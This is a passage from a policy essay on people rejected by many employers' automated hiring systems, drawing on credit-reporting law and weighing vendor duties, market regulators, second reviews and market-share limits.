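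Workday questions whether its software made any difference, pointing out that applicants described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people who join such a case have usually had little success anywhere, and their accounts do not show how often other applicants succeeded.

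A better test would compare how often the same people got through at each kind of employer. Workday's software handles applications for both kinds, so its records, unlike the pymetrics records, might allow this comparison. The comparison could not settle the age claim, however, because, according to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include ages.

### What credit law offers

People have a right to dispute errors in their credit files, whether or not they belong to a protected group. Rejected job applicants mostly lack a similar right. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". If a person disputes an entry, the bureau must investigate for free, normally within 30 days, and must correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or can't verify. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit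 report must tell them so and name the bureau.

The act also requires a lender that investigates a dispute and discovers it reported a false default to tell every national bureau to which it sent the entry. The borrower can then ask a bureau to notify employers that received the report in the past two years and other companies that received it in the past six months. One successful dispute can therefore correct the information behind many decisions, although it does not oblige any of those companies to reconsider.

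But a dispute can only correct factual errors. A man can have a stranger's default removed from his credit file, but he can't dispute the file for being too short or make a scoring company give less weight to a payment he really missed.

Job applicants are now trying to use the same act against hiring scores. In January 2026 they filed a class action, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, against a company whose platform scores applicants. According to Mills, they argue that Eightfold acts as a consumer reporting agency, the legal category that includes credit bureaus, because it compiles profiles of applicants, partly from social media. If the court agrees, Eightfold would have to give applicants notice and a way to challenge their profiles, and applicants would not need to prove discrimination. When Mills described the case in October 2026, the court had not yet ruled on this argument.

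The argument probably applies better to a vendor that gathers outside data, or reuses a profile for several employers, than to one that only scores the résumés an employer sends it. Even then, it would help only some of the people whom every employer rejects. If a vendor had stored another person's game results under the woman's name, she could have them removed. But if she had played the games while ill, the results would be accurate, so she would need a right to play again.

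The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. EU data protection law generally lets people contest such decisions and ask for a human to review them, so a borrower can take a complaint about a score to the agency that produced it instead of to each bank that used it.

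### Four proposals

The table compares four proposals lawmakers could use to build on these laws. For each, it shows who would have to act, what evidence they would need and what the rejected person would get.

| Proposal | Who would act | Evidence | What the person would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for vendors with many clients | The vendor, under a regulator's supervision | Each applicant's results from all the vendor's clients | Corrected data or a new assessment |
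| A regulator for the whole market | A labour, credit or competition agency | Linked results from several vendors | Nothing directly, unless the agency can order a remedy |
| A second look by a different process | The employer or lender | One refusal, or several from the same vendor's models | A new decision that ignores the first |
| A limit on one vendor's share | A competition agency or legislature | How many deployers use each vendor, and how alike its models' rejections are | Possibly a better chance at the next employer |

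The vendor duties would be the easiest to start with, because some vendors can already follow applicants from one client to another. A regulator could require a vendor to publish each year the number of people rejected by all its models, investigate the causes and offer those people a new assessment. At pymetrics, a rule that let people replay the games after three rejections would have cost little and helped anyone whose first results were unusually bad. The vendor would have to use the new results for every later application, or the old ones could keep leading to rejections.

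Vendors would object that they don't set every threshold. Suppose three employers use a model that gives an applicant a score of 0.45. Two reject everyone below 0.5, while the third considers anyone above 0.4. The vendor produced the score, but the employers' thresholds determined which of them rejected the applicant. The law could hold the vendor responsible for the data, the score and any threshold it recommended, and each employer responsible for the threshold it chose and for whether anyone read the applications below it. Vendors would then have to record every client's settings, which would also help settle disputes like the one over Workday.

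A vendor can't see what its competitors' models do, so only a regulator could find people whom several vendors reject. Bommasani and colleagues note that without such monitoring, people can respond mainly after the harm, for instance by suing. Even then, applicants need to know that software was involved, and many do not. Someone with a wrong credit entry can read the file and complain, but a person with ten unexplained rejections may have no reason to suspect a common cause.

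US policy has recently moved away from this kind of monitoring. According to Morrissette's *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (2026), the EEOC voted on 21 July 2026 to scrap the EEO-1, its annual report on companies' staff. The vote opened a public comment period that ran until 24 August. Without the report, regulators would know even less about who gets hired. An agency with a wider task would also need new legal powers, because the EEOC's powers cover only discrimination.

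### What a second look would cost

A guaranteed second review would help the rejected person most directly, but the staff time it requires depends on who qualifies. The pymetrics models rejected roughly 1,000 applications for an average position. If every rejected applicant received a five-minute human review, an employer would need more than 80 hours per position.

A right that began only after several rejections would take far less time. Half an hour for each of the about 3,600 people who applied to four positions and got no recommendation would come to 1,800 hours, or about 12 hours for each of the 156 employers over four years. People who applied to more positions would add to this, but there were far fewer of them.

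The review has to differ enough from the first system to catch its mistakes. A recruiter who can see the low score may agree with it, and another model may rely on the same faulty data. The employer should use a work sample, an interview or a recruiter who has not seen the score. The employer should also not learn how many others rejected the applicant, or the safeguard could become a blacklist. To prevent this, the vendor could mix these applications with a random sample of other rejected ones and send them all for review without saying which are which.

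### Why a limit on market share is a blunt tool

A limit on any one vendor's market share is the least precise of the four proposals, because different vendors' models can reject the same people. If a regulator forced a dominant vendor to give up half its clients, those clients might move to a competitor that used the same base model, and anyone whom both vendors misjudged would be no better off.

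Limits might work better if they applied to the shared component. A regulator could restrict how many employers in one occupation rely on the same model or the same stored test results. It would need evidence that the restriction reduced joint rejections without making the models less accurate. A merger review would be a natural time to ask for that evidence, since one vendor may be about to combine its data with another's. A regulator could examine deals like Harver's purchase of pymetrics in this way.

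### Cause, fault and merit

Companies could object to all these proposals by arguing that no single decision caused the harm. Neumann and Singh explain that in a chain of suppliers like the one behind the workplace chatbot, it can be hard to establish who should fix a problem or compensate the person affected.

The woman's case is different because each of the ten rejections was a cause. If any one employer had interviewed her, she would not have been shut out completely. But none of them owed her an interview, and some may have had good reasons to refuse. Making one employer pay for her whole period of unemployment would hold it responsible for nine decisions it did not make.

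A duty to correct the problem avoids much of this difficulty, because a regulator would not have to prove that anyone was at fault. It could ask who can find the cause and change it. If replacing a stored test result changes the woman's outcome at six of the ten employers, the vendor should correct it, even if it was not careless. If the rejections came from models with nothing in common, a second look would be more useful than a claim against any one company.

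Discrimination law can't help people whose exclusion has nothing to do with a protected trait. Legislators can create rights that don't depend on group membership, as credit law does with the right to accurate information. A general right to a new assessment would add to the protection of Title VII, under which applicants who are victims of discrimination should still be able to seek compensation. It shouldn't become an employer's excuse for leaving a biased model in place.

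Some people whom every employer rejects will be unqualified, and neither a vendor nor a regulator can identify them from the rejections alone. That is a good reason not to award jobs or large payments automatically. It is a weaker reason to refuse a second review, because a recruiter can still reject an unqualified applicant at that stage, and the review takes only half an hour.
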